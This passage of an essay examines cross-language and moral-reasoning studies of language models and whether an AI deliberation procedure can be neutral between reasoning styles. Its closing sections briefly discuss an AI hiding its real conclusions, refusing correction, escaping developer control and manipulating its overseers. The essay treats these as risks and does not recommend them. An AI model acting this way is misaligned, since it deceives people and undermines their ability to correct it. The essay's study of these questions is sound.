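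Researchers could use Omar's essay as a test by asking teachers in Seoul and Michigan what marks are for, what the rule against copying should prevent and what they would do about Omar. If teachers who agreed on the first two questions mostly agreed on the third, regardless of country, their disagreements would come from how they understood the task. If those teachers still divided by country over what to do, pluralists would have a much stronger case than they have from the example of Bob and his friend's car.

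## How current language models reason across languages and moral cases

Teachers in Seoul and Michigan can now ask a chatbot what to do about Omar's essay, and many will ask the same one. If its developers had it work out everyone's moral answers by a single method, with only a few inputs from the person asking, this impersonal deliberation procedure would start from what the model had learned in training. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further toward answers that people approve of. Either stage could make it more inclined to look for the rule than for the circumstances, or the reverse. Researchers have looked for such habits using psychologists' tests and moral cases, but the models they tested are no longer the most capable, so some of the results may be out of date.

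### The same questions in English and Chinese

The best-known study is *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, 100 times in each language. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes three tests of reasoning style:

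- The models read about someone's behavior and rated how far personality and circumstances explained it. They gave circumstances more weight in Chinese.
- They judged valid arguments with implausible conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. They rejected more of these in Chinese.
- They estimated how likely things are to change, for example whether two kindergartners who fight will become lovers as adults. Their estimates were higher in Chinese.

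When prompted in Chinese, the models also more often answered that it depended on the situation, or gave a range instead of one number. The language affected practical advice too. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT recommended an insurance slogan about the family's future when asked in Chinese, and one about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English.

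Lu and colleagues then told the models, in English, to answer as an average person born and living in China. The answers became much like the ones the models gave in Chinese. So the models could produce either style in English, and the language of the question affected only which style they used by default. The models may also have been imitating what English texts say about Chinese people.

Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioral science. Those standards come from studies of people and can mislead when applied to models. An effect size is the gap between two averages divided by how much the scores vary. People vary a lot, but one model answering the same question 100 times may hardly vary at all, so a small gap can produce a large effect size. For example, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026)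 reports a test in which two models rated how often they would ideally feel calm and similar states, on a scale that ends at 5. The average was 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. The 0.21 gap gives an effect size of 0.92, which psychologists would call large.

### Newer models, mixed results

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues' original tests had only 4 to 12 questions each. Those questions had not been released, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 for each of four similar experiments and tried them on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5. A few models answered differently in the two languages on some tests, but language had no overall effect in any of the four experiments. In one, the models estimated the chance that a situation would improve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching languages moved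 the average estimate by about 0.005, while adding a remark that people often grow and change moved it by 0.165.

These results are weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues than they seem. Sun and Wang's sample instructions told the models not to assume anything about cultural background. In the test about explaining behavior, they report telling the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If Lu and colleagues are right about the effect of such roles, that instruction alone would remove much of the difference between languages.

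Hu and colleagues, including Kaiping Peng from the experiment about mothers and daughters, gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 several of the classic tasks. If Chinese prompts brought out a holistic style, the values in the first and third rows below would be higher in Chinese, and those in the second would be lower.

| What they measured | GPT-4o in Chinese | GPT-4o in English | ERNIE 4.5 in Chinese | ERNIE 4.5 in English |
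|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing things by relationship (seagull with sky, not dog) | 8.90 | 7.30 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| Explaining an employee's lateness by the employee's own traits, from 1 to 7 | 4.70 | 4.65 | 4.66 | 4.84 |
| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | 8.57 | 8.75 | 11.56 | 13.06 |

GPT-4o fits the prediction only in the first row and ERNIE only in the second. In the other two rows ERNIE was more holistic in English. Language made a large difference to each model's pairings, but in opposite directions, so the averages across the two models are nearly equal (7.10 against 7.04). The picture task is also a doubtful measure, because a model that writes more will mention more objects.

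Other comparisons also conflict. *AI models as cultural beings*, by Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that several versions of ChatGPT and Baidu's chatbot largely matched the cultures they were trained in. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o's picture captions were more holistic in Japanese than in English, and that its Spanish captions resembled the English ones. But *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost identical answers about words like "this" and "that" in Chinese and English, though human speakers of the two languages differ.

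Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's answers as much as a change of culture would. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that superficial changes, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often had larger effects than real differences between human cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, studied values rather than reasoning style. They gave models instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone and placed the models on a map based on surveys from 88 countries. Changing only the tone moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

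For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation from random sampling to the variation from rewording, then divided the sum by how much the models differed from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning this combined variation was larger than the differences between models. The ratio can also be high because the models agree, which makes the divisor small. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that could be placed fell in the self-expression half of the map, which fits earlier findings of a Western lean. The general lean in values therefore seems real, even though a model's exact position means little. No equally consistent pattern has emerged for reasoning style.

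### Like verdicts on like cases

A model could reason holistically in one language and analytically in another and still judge moral cases well. Hare's requirement that like cases get like verdicts suggests a more direct test of its moral judgment, which is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the verdict changes.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to decide who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

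| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model judged the same text again | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| One sentence removed, or a trivial detail added or altered | 7.5% |
| The story retold in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual style | 24.3% |

The trivial edits changed the models' answers little more than their ordinary inconsistency did. The retellings changed them much more, though a holistic reasoner could defend some of those changes. If Phoebe describes her quarrel with her daughter, a listener may allow for her wanting to look good, but has less reason to do so if a neighbor describes it.

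No such defense applies when verdicts change with the layout of the instructions. When only the layout varied, such as whether the explanation or the verdict came first, the verdicts matched 67.6% of the time. Agreement might be higher on an ordinary mix of disputes, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had chosen equal numbers of cases for each verdict, including that nobody was at fault, where models were least stable.

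Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put an unrelated story, such as one about a foul smell, before a moral choice. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the right action. Pleasant and neutral stories also made it less likely to do so, so the extra text itself, whatever its content, seems to cause much of the effect. The larger GPT-4.1 was often unaffected.

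These experiments test only whether a model ignores what it should ignore. Both a wise model and one that applied a single crude rule to everything would pass. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, used a stricter test that does favor the analytic style. They asked three fairly small models to answer as a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist or a deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules. Each model answered three versions of a question about the same scenario. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked whether the answers contradicted each other. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

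Some of those contradictions are surely real. But the three versions stressed slightly different moral tensions, and someone with McDowell's view of virtue would expect the right answer to change with them. A translation that turns "honesty comes first here" into "honesty comes first" can also create a contradiction the model never wrote. And a model would get a perfect score if it simply repeated the same maxim three times.

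### When the circumstances do change

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied details that many people think matter. In their dilemmas, someone can break a moral rule for a good purpose, for example by smuggling illegal medicine to a sick person. In some versions they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, in others they described the suffering vividly, and in others they replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They compared 22 models with 132 people, who judged 20 of the scenarios.

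Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The people did too, but their answers shifted most when the person in need was close to them (12.2 points), less when the suffering was vivid (10.5) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3). For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond like them when the circumstances changed.

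Sauter and Schirmer measure how much an answer changes, not how good it is. A care ethicist may see a shift toward family as sensitivity, while Mozi would probably have called it favoritism. Spelling out the benefits should perhaps not change the answer, because the researchers meant to keep the outcomes the same. Their scoring favors neither style of reasoning unless someone treats the average human response as the target. A model would then do best by copying people's partiality along with their good sense.

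### Grading the reasoning

Many moral questions have more than one defensible answer, so *MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning rather than its decision. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for something very harmful to +3 for something essential. A model reasoning about Omar's essay might earn points for noticing his father's illness and for asking what is fair to students who did their own work, and lose points for advising Ruth to hide the copying. Another AI model checks which criteria the reasoning meets. The best possible score is 100.

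About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, which suits a holistic reasoner. Another 24% concern explaining how the considerations bear on one another, 13% concern clear, systematic reasoning, and the rest concern whether the advice is helpful and harmless. The scoring comes close to presupposing the complementarity view, because a model needs both kinds of skill to do well. Someone who simply saw that Ruth should go to the hospital but could not say why would score poorly. The experts may also share a reasoning style, since 83% were from the United States, Britain or Canada, while one was from Korea and none were from China or Japan.

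Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, so MoReBench has a second score that adjusts for length. A model can raise its first score by mentioning as many circumstances as possible, but the added length counts against it in the second.

The researchers tested whether the criteria favored particular conclusions by having experts write good arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. That is reassuring if both answers are defensible, but it also means that a well-argued mistake could score highly. For example, the complex speeches of statesmen who tolerated slavery might have scored well.

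Models' results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict their results on MoReBench. In a separate set of 150 examples covering five ethical theories, models favored Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. Both theories start from a general principle, so this could reflect a tendency toward analytic reasoning, or the training data may just have included more about Bentham and Kant.

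### What Anthropic asks for

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the character and behavior it wants from its Claude models. It generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and hopes Claude will have the "practical wisdom" to apply those values in real situations. It thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be so severe that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate it. These reasons resemble those Hooker, McKeever and Ridge give for having principles even if good judgment often goes beyond them.

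A commentary in Lawfare calls the document Aristotelian to its core. That description fits the document's emphasis on practical wisdom, but Anthropic also wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might write. McDowell doubted that anyone could write down what a virtuous person knows, so this part of the aim suits a generalist at least as well as a particularist.

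A developer's stated aim doesn't show how its models behave. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI kept to moral rules more than older ones did and responded less to context. The Claude models they name, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before Anthropic's constitution, so the finding doesn't show whether the constitution has the effect Anthropic wants. The finding also may not conflict with what Anthropic wants, because keeping to a rule can be good judgment when the added context should not change the answer.

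A better test would use cases where people in different cultures already agree about which circumstances matter. Ruth's decisions about her nephew's mark, his fever and his call from the hospital might qualify. If a model got all three right in both English and Korean, regardless of who told the story or how the instructions were laid out, that would be real evidence of practical wisdom.

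## Whether an AI's deliberation procedure can be neutral

Ruth's three decisions make a good test because most people would agree about them. Where people disagree, developers have no agreed answers to check an AI against, but they could specify a method instead. An impersonal deliberation procedure would take a few inputs, such as what a person cares about and how strongly, and derive what she would value after careful reflection. Developers would then not have to write their own moral opinions into the system, and nobody could complain of being judged by special rules. But any method of reflection is a way of reasoning, so if people can reason well in different ways, choosing one method for everybody may already favor some of them.

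### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made the best-known proposal of this kind. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would ask for if he knew better his "volition". He wanted an AI to work out the volition of humanity, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed strongly enough. He proposed three measures of how far to trust a result:

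- Spread is how unpredictable someone's wishes are. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how far they conflict. Someone who wouldn't want a banana if she had one, but would complain if she didn't, is muddled.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure, whose first task would be to find out what procedure people want.

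Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify an AI's goal precisely using indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a process for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. In Christiano's version, a hypothetical person reflects for as long as she needs, with a computer to help her, and her final verdict defines the AI's goal. Nobody has to run the process, because the AI can estimate how it would end. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good I would judge it to be after idealized reflection. The AI then picks the action with the highest expected value. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that wasn't obviously terrible, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling an AI.

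In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, examined the view of value behind such proposals, which holds that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealization. His main question is which process to use. A robot programmed to maximize paperclips needs no idealizing because its goal is explicit, but people have a tangle of desires, habits and principles that different processes could turn into different values. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, which recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. He doesn't know whether to regard this being as a wiser self or an alien.

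In January 2026 Carlsmith returned to the subject from a more practical angle. People use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether concern for others covers pigs in medical experiments, and advanced AIs will have to do a lot of this. He suspects that some of these questions have no objectively correct answer. If so, people will want AIs to extend their concepts in a human-like way. He adds that people might differ in how they extend them, so developers will have to ask whose way of doing philosophy an AI should follow, just as they already have to ask whose values it should serve.

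### Where a style gets in

A developer has to make at least five choices that can favor one style of reasoning.

| Step | A more analytic choice | A more holistic or dialectical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the case | State the options in a few lines | Include the history and everyone involved |
| Deciding which features count | Count only what a general rule could mention | Count whatever seems to matter in this case |
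| Handling conflicting judgments | Reject the less certain one | Keep both and look for what each has right |
| Combining considerations | Give each a fixed weight | Let one change the weight or direction of another |
| Stopping | Stop when no conflict remains | Stop when the overall view is stable, even if tensions remain |

The early steps of a deliberation procedure can matter more than the later ones. If an AI begins by summarizing Omar's case as "a student copied two pages", it has discarded his father's illness before it starts reasoning. A procedure that allows only a few personal inputs also decontextualizes, because it assumes that most of a person's circumstances are irrelevant to how she should reflect.

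A stopping point is just as hard to justify. Carlsmith considers defining a person's values as whatever ten copies of that person would conclude after thinking for a thousand years. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. More time also wouldn't help if the developer chose a rule that ends reflection only when every tension is gone, since someone who thinks some moral tensions are real would never finish.

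### Two sisters and a promise

Suppose Clara and Nora have promised their elderly father that he can stay in his own house, without strangers in it. He has started having falls. The sisters agree on the facts and that his safety should count for 60% and the promise for 40%. They also agree on how well each option does, from 0 to 10.

| Option | Safety | Promise | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
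| He stays at home without help | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| He stays at home with a daily carer | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| He moves to a care home | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |

Clara thinks that when two obligations clash, one has to find out which of them really binds. Nora thinks both go on binding and that they should do as well as they can by each. An AI could handle the conflict in several ways:

- It could let the more important consideration decide and use the other only to break ties. It would then recommend the care home.
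- It could keep both considerations and weigh them. It would then recommend the carer.
- It could refuse to recommend a change until the sisters have resolved the conflict. Their father would then stay at home without help.

Wanting to honor both obligations may itself be a value, in which case the sisters don't share all their values, but a form asking people what they care about would not have captured this difference. The percentages are also ambiguous. Sixty percent could mean how much safety matters compared with the promise, in which case letting safety decide alone misuses the number. It could also mean how sure the sisters are that safety is the binding obligation, in which case Clara's approach makes more sense. People who fill in such a form rarely say which they mean, so whoever designs the procedure will often decide for them.

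The recommendations don't correspond exactly to the two styles. Adding up weighted scores is as analytic as any method, yet here it gives the answer Nora would favor. The difference between the recommendations also depends on the scores. If the sisters had rated the carer at 4 for safety, the carer's total would have fallen to 5.2 and both methods would have favored the care home.

### The argument against neutrality

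The case suggests a general argument:

1. Every deliberation procedure needs a rule for what to do when a person's judgments conflict.
2. Every such rule favors some style of reasoning.
3. So no deliberation procedure is neutral between styles.

A procedure that only corrected factual mistakes would be an exception to the first premise, since nobody has to choose between Fred's values to tell him where the diamond is. But Clara and Nora already have the facts. Carlsmith suspects that much of idealization's appeal comes from cases like Fred's, while getting a verdict from conflicting values is harder. Christiano's procedure lets the reflecting person handle her conflicts however she likes, so the rule comes from her, and the conditions under which she reflects may change it. A procedure that halts at every conflict also has a rule, which is to halt. So the premise seems true of any procedure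 that does more than correct factual mistakes.

The second premise is false as it stands. If the AI tossed a coin between the carer and the care home, it would favor neither sister's way of thinking, though both would be appalled because a coin toss ignores all their reasons. A critic can repair the premise by limiting it to rules that respond to reasons. Even then, the rule against concluding both a statement and its denial in the same sense seems to favor hardly anybody. No experiment has shown that dialectical reasoners reject that rule, and dialetheists would want exceptions only for a few strange sentences. But the rule settles very little, because the sisters don't contradict themselves when they say that their father's safety and their promise both matter.

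The repaired premise is probably true of the rules that settle most moral conflicts, but a rule can favor a style a lot or a little. Few people would mind which rule the AI used if switching from Clara's to Nora's changed two recommendations in a hundred, but they would if it changed forty. The argument shows that a procedure that responds to reasons can't be perfectly neutral, not that all procedures are equally biased.

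### What coherence requires

How much a procedure favors Clara depends partly on what its designers mean by coherence. Philosophers usually describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced. A person starts with judgments about cases and looks for principles that account for them. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she is less sure of and continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

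Clara might try the principle that a promise binds unless keeping it would put someone in serious danger. This permits the care home. Then she remembers that they also promised to respect their father's refusal of a risky operation, and she is sure they should keep that promise even though he may die without it. So she revises the principle to distinguish dangers he understands and accepts from dangers he no longer grasps. This gives her a reason to find out how well he understands his falls, which she might not otherwise have thought to do.

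Nora can also reach an equilibrium. She may judge that both obligations bind and that the sisters owe their father something for whichever one they fail to meet, and these judgments are consistent. Reflective equilibrium favors Clara only if its designers require more than consistency, such as a few simple principles or a final state with no unresolved conflicts. Carlsmith asks how much weight simplicity should have against intuition, and points out that if reaching equilibrium makes an answer right, no independent truth can settle this. He also asks why coherence should be able to eliminate a person's other values when it could be one value among many.

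People might also reach different views depending on the order in which they read, meet people and have experiences. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether reading the novel is part of reflecting well, and if she read it, she would say that it was.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how a demand for coherence could work against people like Nora. He calls it muddle when someone will be unhappy whatever she chooses, which seems to include Sartre's student and most people who see two real duties in conflict. Muddle reduces how much a wish counts. In his illustration, a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and unmuddled preference of 10%. If an AI treated ambivalence as muddle, a large majority who saw both sides of a question could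 lose to a small minority who saw only one. Yudkowsky changed his mind before he finished writing, and decided that these weighting rules belonged mainly in a society people might later choose, and should enter the starting procedure only if they didn't make it too hard to change.

### Five designs

Developers have to choose a deliberation procedure even when they know it can't be perfectly neutral. The table lists five designs, what an AI built to each one would tell the sisters, and what a developer has to assume in choosing it.

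| Design | What the sisters get | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Require consistency throughout | One ranking of the options | Any conflict that remains is a mistake |
| Make style a personal input | The care home for Clara, the carer for Nora | Neither style is better, or people may use the worse one |
| Run both styles and keep what they agree on | Advice not to leave their father without help | Agreement between styles is a sign of truth |
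| Let the styles bargain or vote | Probably the carer, which is Nora's first choice and Clara's second | Each style deserves a share in the decision |
| Return unresolved conflicts to the person | An account of the conflict, and the decision back | The sisters' own verdict has authority, and the decision can wait |

Much current practice is closest to requiring consistency. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the usual methods of training a model on human preferences assume that a reward or utility function represents those preferences well. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes or makes them equal. It can represent compromises between values, as the consistent answers about bombing and soldiers' lives showed, but it can't represent the preferences of someone who, like Nagel, thinks that some values can't be compared. Such a person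 may refuse to rank two options even though she doesn't think they are equally good, so recording her answer as a tie would misrepresent her view.

The sisters have to make one decision about their father, so an AI that gives each of them the answer that suits her reasoning style would leave their disagreement unresolved, even if treating style as a personal input sounds more respectful. The AI would also have to find out what a person's style is. Questionnaires about dialectical thinking are poor predictors of how people explain behavior, and many people change their approach with the task. Carlsmith also objects that the AI would use a person's preference about method to judge all her other values without ever judging that preference. If Phoebe's method were to accept whatever her grandmother would have said, the AI could never help her notice that her grandmother was sometimes wrong.

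Keeping only what both styles agree on makes the AI more reliable if the styles make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. Both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so they will agree on 68% of questions and be right on about 94% of those. But if one model runs both styles and has learned the same prejudices for each, they may always agree and still be right only 80% of the time. The design also gives no answer to the questions on which they disagree, and those are usually the ones people need help with. In the sisters' case, it rules out only the option both sisters already ranked last.

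Bargaining or voting would produce an answer more often, but somebody has to decide how many votes each reasoning style gets. If a developer adds a second version of the holistic style with its own vote, the holistic side wins more often without having better reasons. Compromise also isn't neutral between people who value it and people who don't. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that compromise is itself a rule about how to make rules, and that people can hardly get rid of it if they have to compromise on how to do so. Carlsmith is a little more hopeful. He thinks the parties could all reject a voting system under which everybody loses badly, even if they are unsure which system is best.

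Returning conflicts to the person seems to assume the least about reasoning style, but the AI still has to judge when a conflict counts as unresolved and how to describe it. Yudkowsky similarly wanted a young AI to leave a problem pending and call a programmer when people's wishes were too muddled or unpredictable. Clara and Nora may feel that they asked for advice and got their own question back. But the AI can make the question easier by telling them that the answer depends only on whether the house would score 4 or 5 for safety with a carer, which a nurse could help them judge in an afternoon. The main drawback is delay. Their father still uses the stairs alone while they think, so this design works best where waiting does little harm.

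### Asking people to choose the procedure

Carlsmith explains why it is hard to settle the matter by letting people choose the procedure themselves. If the AI asks Nora which procedure she wants now, she may be as torn about methods as she is about her father, or she may choose badly. If it asks what she would choose after reflecting well, it needs to know what reflecting well is, which was the original question. He compares this to holding a vote on the best voting system and insisting that people use the best system for that vote.

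Accepting any procedure that people would endorse after going through it sets far too low a bar. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing. Clara's method could likewise lead her to approve of it for removing her conflicts, and Nora's could lead her to approve of it for not hiding hers.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a similar difficulty for any system that has to learn its final values, the things it wants for their own sake. Judging between final values seems to require a further standard. Yudkowsky accepts that a procedure can't start from nothing. He hopes that a decent first procedure would lead people to a better one, but admits that different decent starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own criterion.

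Having each sister try both methods would avoid the most direct form of circularity, in which a method is used to justify itself. Suppose each sister works through ten family decisions by her own method and ten by the other's, then says which results she can live with. If both come to prefer Nora's method for promises and Clara's for medical risks, each method has support from someone who didn't start with it. But the order in which they tried the methods might have influenced them, and each may still prefer her own. In that case, the AI would learn what each sister wants but not who is right.

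Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers they can choose whether to follow. In his view, deciding what to value is partly an act of creation, so no calculation of what someone would choose can replace her actual choice. A moral realist will reply that people can create bad values as easily as good ones. But both could agree that a person's endorsement gives an AI permission to advise her in a certain way, which is valuable and doesn't depend on her being right.

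### Method, outcome and justification

People who ask for a neutral procedure may want any of these:

- Neutrality of method, meaning that no step belongs to one style more than another.
- Neutrality of outcome, meaning that people of each style are equally likely to get answers they would have reached themselves.
- Neutrality of justification, meaning that the reasons for adopting the procedure don't assume that one style is better.

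Pilots and air traffic controllers from different countries use English as a common language. This favors people who grew up speaking it, but the case for having a common language doesn't depend on English being better than Korean. Similarly, a deliberation procedure could be justified on neutral grounds even if neither its method nor its outcome is neutral.

If the repaired argument is right, no procedure that responds to reasons can be neutral in method. Researchers could measure neutrality of outcome by giving a procedure many cases and comparing its answers with those of people who reason in different ways, but it isn't clear that they should aim for it. A procedure that pleased slaveholders and abolitionists equally often in the 1850s would have been a bad one. If people who reason in one way make more mistakes about some kind of question, a good procedure will disagree with them more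 often on those questions.

Neutrality of justification is the most promising of these goals, but people disagree about how much of it is necessary. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about how philosophy makes progress, thinks that solving some of the problems of planning a good future seems to require finding the right way to reflect on values, with an argument so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing. No method in the history of philosophy has met that standard. A more modest aim is to give the sisters reasons that each can accept without first giving up her own style of reasoning. For example, Clara and Nora could both accept advice to find out how well their father understands his falls.

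### The dispute over AI philosophers

An AI might find such reasons where people have failed, a possibility that came under active dispute in 2026. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models somewhere below philosophy Ph.D. students and above most undergraduates. He argues that evolution selected people for survival, not philosophy, yet they seem to have learned some philosophical truths, so AIs deliberately trained for the subject should be able to do better.

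He describes a plan by Carl Shulman in which developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or basic rules for forming beliefs. Some would give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to general principles or simple theories. The developers would test the constitutions on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust the ones that do best on questions such as the sisters'.

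This would be a way to choose a reasoning style by its record, without assuming at the start that one is better. That justification could appeal to both Clara and Nora. The plan is weakest where it moves from checkable questions to moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that science may mainly reward simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with. Reasoning might then make an AI more coherent without making it more correct, like the consistent fanatic who troubled Hare. Carlsmith has a more basic doubt, because he sees no obvious reason to apply the standards of physics to values at all if no independent moral truth exists. The plan is therefore easier for a moral realist to defend than for someone who thinks people partly create their values.

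Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, also proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, that the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as most readers of great philosophers can. In a Forethought interview with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. The process could also pass on a style of reasoning. If the philosophers prefer tidy principles, they will pass AIs that share this preference, and those AIs will grade the next generation. Adelstein would ask graders to judge skill rather than agreement, but philosophers from different traditions disagree about what skill is.

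A commenter in the online discussion *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* makes a similar point about training data, finding ChatGPT "quite analytic by default", which friends who work in continental philosophy, the tradition of Hegel and Sartre, dislike. "Analytic" here means the school dominant in English-speaking universities, which overlaps with analytic reasoning in its emphasis on explicit argument but is not the same thing. Anyone who selects texts to train a good AI philosopher has to decide which of these traditions counts as good philosophy.

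Training for good behavior could cause a different kind of distortion. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Wei Dai argues roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it.
2. On some of the live possibilities, such as that there is an objective morality, serving human wishes would sometimes be wrong.
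3. So an AI that reasoned well couldn't be sure that it ought to serve human wishes.
4. Training that rewards an AI for being sure may therefore suppress or distort its reasoning.

The AI might come to deny that objective morality exists, because that view fits best with obeying people. It might also profess uncertainty about values in general but never apply it to its own, or hide its real conclusions. One reply in the discussion is that developers could divide the work among several systems. One system would do philosophical research without regarding itself as an agent with interests, another would plan on behalf of people, and simple tools would follow instructions. That might work, but someone would still have to choose the research system's method.

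The organizers of the first *AI Philosophy Competition* are gathering some evidence. Entrants had until October 31, 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced them. The prizes include $5,000 for creative methods, and the results are due at the end of January. The twelve judges announced so far, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, work mostly in the analytic tradition. Their verdict will be good evidence of whether AI can write philosophy that such philosophers admire, but weaker evidence of whether it can reason fairly between Clara and Nora.

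### A thin shared core

Even if nobody can show that one full procedure is best, people might still agree that an AI shouldn't act on all its conclusions at once and should stay open to correction. Yudkowsky's proposal included a similar safeguard, requiring less agreement to prevent an action than to take it. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it.

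Carlsmith's 2026 essay gives a reason to think a thin core could be enough for much of what an AI has to do. He thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and don't seize power, and use them to help people take the next few steps well. He doesn't think they should be building an AI to run the universe, which might need exactly the right values. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or copy itself out of its developer's control. An AI that is unsure about a harder question can often ask.

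Both sisters could accept the core for their own reasons. Clara knows that she may have overlooked an exception to her principle, and Nora expects circumstances to change. They might try a carer for three months and then reconsider, keeping the house in case moving to the care home would have been a mistake. This is close to what Nora already wanted. Clara could fairly object that a broken hip is not reversible either, so "take the step you can undo" doesn't favor one option until someone decides which losses matter most.

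Caution also favors the status quo. An adviser who had told Congress in 1850 to avoid large changes and remain open to correction would have left millions of people enslaved in the meantime. Openness to correction has a similar weakness, which Wei Dai points out in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. If people are worse than an AI at strategy and philosophy, the AI will often have to accept mistaken corrections. The usual answer is that nobody can yet tell whether an AI that refuses correction is wiser than its critics or just mistaken, and that seems enough to justify requiring it to accept correction for now.

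The core is least adequate when the AI can influence the people who are supposed to correct it. Carlsmith gives manipulation as his main example of a concept that AIs must extend to new cases in a way people would endorse, because mistakes could be catastrophic and hard to notice. Suppose the AI tells Nora that her wish to honor both obligations is a failure to face facts, and this persuades her to choose the care home. The AI may have helped her see that she was avoiding a painful decision, or, if both obligations really did bind, talked her out of a true belief. Her being glad afterward doesn't show which happened. To determine that, someone would need a view about whether her way of reasoning was a mistake.
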